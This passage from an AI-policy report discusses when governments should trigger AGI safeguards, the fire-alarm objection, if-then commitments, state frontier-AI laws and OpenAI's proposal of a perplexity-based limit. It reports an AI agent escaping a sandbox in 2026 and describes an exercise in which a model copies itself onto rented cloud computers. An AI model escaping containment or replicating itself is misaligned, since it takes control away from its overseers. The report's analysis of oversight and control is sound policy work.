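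Mengesha and colleagues tried to identify the "now" measures systematically by collecting hypothetical crises involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each kind, they varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm, so that the scenarios would not all be versions of the same event. They then rated the capabilities a government would need in each crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the prioritisation rules they tried. One rule, which counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, favoured containing AI systems already in use.

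If that result holds, a government could start working on coordination before agreeing on how likely any crisis is. But the team had rated only 13 of its 65 government capabilities, none more than twice, and it treats the ranking as tentative.

### How far ahead must a trigger be?

For measures that should wait, the right trigger depends on how long they take to put in place and how fast AI is improving. If L is the time horizon at which the safeguard must be ready, s is the number of months needed to prepare it, and d is the number of months in which the time horizon doubles, then

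trigger = L / 2^(s/d)

Suppose that a time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, is the level of concern, and that a safeguard takes 18 months to put in place. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double five times in those 18 months, so work on the safeguard must start when the horizon reaches 167/32, or about five hours. If they double every seven months, they will double about 2.6 times, and work can start at about 28 hours.

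A trigger of 40 hours would give only seven months' notice at the faster pace and 14 at the slower one, even though it is less than a quarter of the level of concern. The table shows how the trigger changes with the time needed for preparation.

| Time to put the safeguard in place | Trigger if horizons double every 3.6 months | Trigger if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53 hours | 92 hours |
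| 12 months | 17 hours | 51 hours |
| 18 months | 5 hours | 28 hours |
| 24 months | 1.6 hours | 16 hours |

The longest time horizon METR has measured is now 27 hours. A government that started work on the 18-month safeguard today would finish in June 2028. At the faster pace of progress, AI would reach the level of concern eight or nine months before then. At the slower pace, the safeguard would be ready only just in time.

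A real trigger also needs some margin. If three months pass between a company building a model and METR publishing its horizon, the safeguard effectively takes 21 months, and the two triggers fall to about three hours and 21 hours. The horizons could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3, as an earlier section explained, and allowing for that adds another four to eight months.

Nobody knows which pace will hold, so the government has to weigh the risk of acting too early against the risk of acting too late. If it acts at five hours and horizons then double every seven months, the safeguard is ready about 17 months early. If it waits for 28 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months, the safeguard is nearly nine months late. When both paces are equally likely, the five-hour trigger is better if a month without a needed safeguard does more than about twice as much harm as a month of having it too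 soon. If the faster pace has only a 20% chance, a month's delay must do about eight times as much harm as a month of having the safeguard too soon.

The harm from acting a month too early is easy to underestimate, partly because nobody can count the research that people never began. Sarma and colleagues note that the burden of complying with rules favours large companies over start-ups, that limits on open models can concentrate power in a few laboratories, and that rules can hamper defensive uses of AI. They also warn that the threat of catastrophe, if taken far enough, can justify almost any precaution. The comparison is therefore more useful for a particular safeguard, with its own drawbacks, than for regulation in general.

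Often the best remedy is to shorten the preparation. If a government had already drafted the rules and hired the staff, leaving only six months' work, it could wait until AI reached a horizon of 53 hours at the faster pace, which has not happened yet. Much of the "now" work in the first table also lets governments postpone expensive decisions until they know more.

### The fire-alarm objection

The calculation assumes that people will act when AI reaches the trigger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks that no sign of approaching AGI will make people feel that action is warranted. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students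 who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish, so each stays calm and watches the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He argues that progress in AI produces only ambiguous signs, like the smoke, and never an alarm. When AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, some people could see a sign of approaching AGI, and others could reply that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

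Yudkowsky adds that even leading inventors have underestimated how close their own breakthroughs were. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, quotes his conclusion that people who wait for certainty will on average not act "until after it's essentially over".

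Events since 2017 partly support Yudkowsky's argument. He expected experts to keep disagreeing until AGI was very close, and in 2026 they still disagreed. Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, while the typical expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave it only about a 40% chance by 2050. Yudkowsky also expected that saying AGI was ten or 15 years away would become respectable only shortly before it arrived. Company heads and many forecasters have been giving that estimate, or earlier dates, for several years. Either AGI is now close or such forecasts became respectable earlier than he predicted.

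The objection is strongest against waiting for an event that will convince everyone. It is weaker against an agreed trigger, which only has to be clear enough for people to tell that AI has reached it. One reader replied to the essay that smoke is public too, like an alarm, and that people obey alarms largely because they have practised since childhood. On that view, governments need drills more than better signals. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a suitable exercise, which supposes that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers today. Officials would have to work out who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power it would have to shut the model down.

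Yudkowsky describes something close to a set of triggers. Borrowing an example from Stuart Russell, he imagines that astronomers learn that aliens will land in 30 years. He says anyone who thinks it is too early to prepare should have a schedule of what to do and when to start, and that without one they are just procrastinating. The same test applies to governments that say they will respond to AGI when the evidence is clearer.

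He also asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One was confident that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on a set of common-sense pronoun puzzles, but within a few months a new result came unexpectedly close. Governments could easily use the same question to decide when to review their own assumptions. Advisers who think that AGI is decades away could write down what they do not expect in the next two years, and officials could reconsider that forecast whenever one of those things happened.

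Triggers help much less if AGI depends on a sudden discovery. Another reader compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 comes up. If the final step towards AGI is like that, no measured trend will give 18 months' notice, and only the safeguards already in place will help. This is another reason to do the cheap and slow work now.

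### Thresholds that passed without a response

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional examinations and surpassed tests that researchers had designed to last for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) similarly observes that people had discussed the Turing test for decades, yet daily life carried on when AI passed it.

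According to Sarma and colleagues, the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, people dispute what reaching it means once AI does so, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would use indicators to update assessments rather than to commit governments to particular actions.

However, the history is weaker evidence against triggers than it seems. No government had promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam, so the lack of a response does not show that governments would ignore a threshold tied to a plan. The same RAND study recommends "explicit triggers for reassessment" and suggests two that should make planners revise any assumption of a late date: AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

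The second trigger shows why the wording matters. OpenAI's October figure of 46% is a success rate for short tasks that researchers chose to hand over to AI. Although that figure is close to half, the share of all AI research that AI has automated could be far lower. If the trigger only requires a review, officials can settle such questions during the review. If it automatically halted the training of new models, companies would have a strong reason to dispute the definition.

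A reasonable compromise is to make responses automatic when they are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra testing or a short delay before release. For costly or lasting measures, a trigger could instead require a named official to decide by a fixed date and explain the decision in public.

### Commitments made in advance

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has argued for "if-then commitments", in which a company or government names a dangerous capability and states what it will do if a model acquires it. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users could not obtain that help. Nobody has to predict when a model will acquire the capability. Sceptics can also agree to the commitment more easily, because it requires little action if the capability never appears.

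Leading AI companies' safety frameworks follow this pattern. Most of their thresholds concern particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, rather than AGI. These thresholds are easier to test for, and a system might cross several of them long before it met any definition of AGI.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the published thresholds differ considerably between companies, that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one, and that competition tends to outweigh voluntary restraint. They therefore want governments to harmonise, check and enforce the companies' commitments. Governments would also need commitments of their own, with the people, money and legal authority settled well before any model crosses a threshold.

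A company may also stop work for reasons that its tests did not cover. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes stop, but the risk of losing ground to rivals might make it hesitate to do so again unless they face the same rule.

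### Laws and institutions in December 2026

In the United States, the main legal duties to monitor advanced AI come from the states. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe three similar state laws.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
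| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The California law requires each large developer to explain its own thresholds and follow the framework it has published, but it sets no level of capability at which a company must stop. The state can therefore enforce what was a voluntary if-then commitment, though the company still chooses both the condition and the response. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so they give warning only of later problems.

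The law also relies on training compute, which is becoming a less reliable measure of a model's capability. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were the most capable at the time. The requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model may therefore not cover them, although a company is still subject to the law if it has trained even one model above the threshold. One reason for the mismatch, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, is that some kinds of training improve capability more than others for the same compute. Training a model to reason can add a great deal with comparatively little compute.

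The UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both public bodies, also test advanced models directly, sometimes before their release. The American review is voluntary and gives the government no power to approve or block a model.

Some outside assessors now work inside the companies. Anthropic has compared METR's six staff there to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. At the current pace, the time horizon would almost double during a three-month delay.

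Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The figure for AI research could serve as the trigger that RAND suggests if companies measured it the same way and outsiders checked it.

The American body with the most direct responsibility for AGI is the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 required the department to set up by April 2026. The committee must study how advanced AI, including AGI, might develop, draw up a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its remit is military, so it would not decide how civilian agencies respond.

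These arrangements give governments far more information than they had two years ago, but few specify what anyone must do with it. If an assessor at Anthropic discovered that AI research had suddenly accelerated, for example, none of the three state laws would make that a reason for the government to act.

### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that all developers could share. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for comparing models by perplexity and using it in common safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures as a start.

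Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. (Strictly, models predict fragments of words.) It comes directly from the loss L in the scaling laws described earlier:

perplexity = eᴸ

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely words. Since log₂ 8 is 3, it could store the text using three bits per word. A model with a perplexity of 4 would need only two, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it more. Pachocki thinks most of what AI can do comes from learning to predict, and that other techniques mainly make use of it.

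Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman based a policy on the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

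In effect this is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, with perplexity as the trigger. But the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, because agreeing on a measure is a necessary first step, but the rule cannot constrain any company until somebody sets a number.

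Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who is unsure whether it is suitable for setting a limit but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because so much of companies' progress now comes from using compute more efficiently. A more efficient algorithm lowers perplexity even when compute stays the same, so a perplexity limit would reflect improvements that a compute limit would miss.

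Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers perplexity excellent for research because it helps predict how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, when it learns from text. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, so a limit on the first stage would encourage companies to put more effort into the second. Companies could also game the measure easily.

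*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulation becomes more complex when progress moves beyond the "pretraining frontier", meaning the abilities that companies can reach by scaling up the first stage of training alone. It recommends more transparency and oversight at technical bottlenecks, rather than reliance on a single measure of training.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' private models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, so a year's worth of improvement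 would take up to about 23 months.

In the earlier example, a slowdown of that size would stretch the doubling time from 3.6 months to about seven and raise the trigger for an 18-month safeguard from five hours to 28. This assumes that time horizons would slow as much as the index, which nobody has tested. Ivanov also doubts that the result would transfer well, because his models come from a period with no limit on perplexity. Companies facing a limit would work harder on everything it left out, as Kaplan expects, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller.
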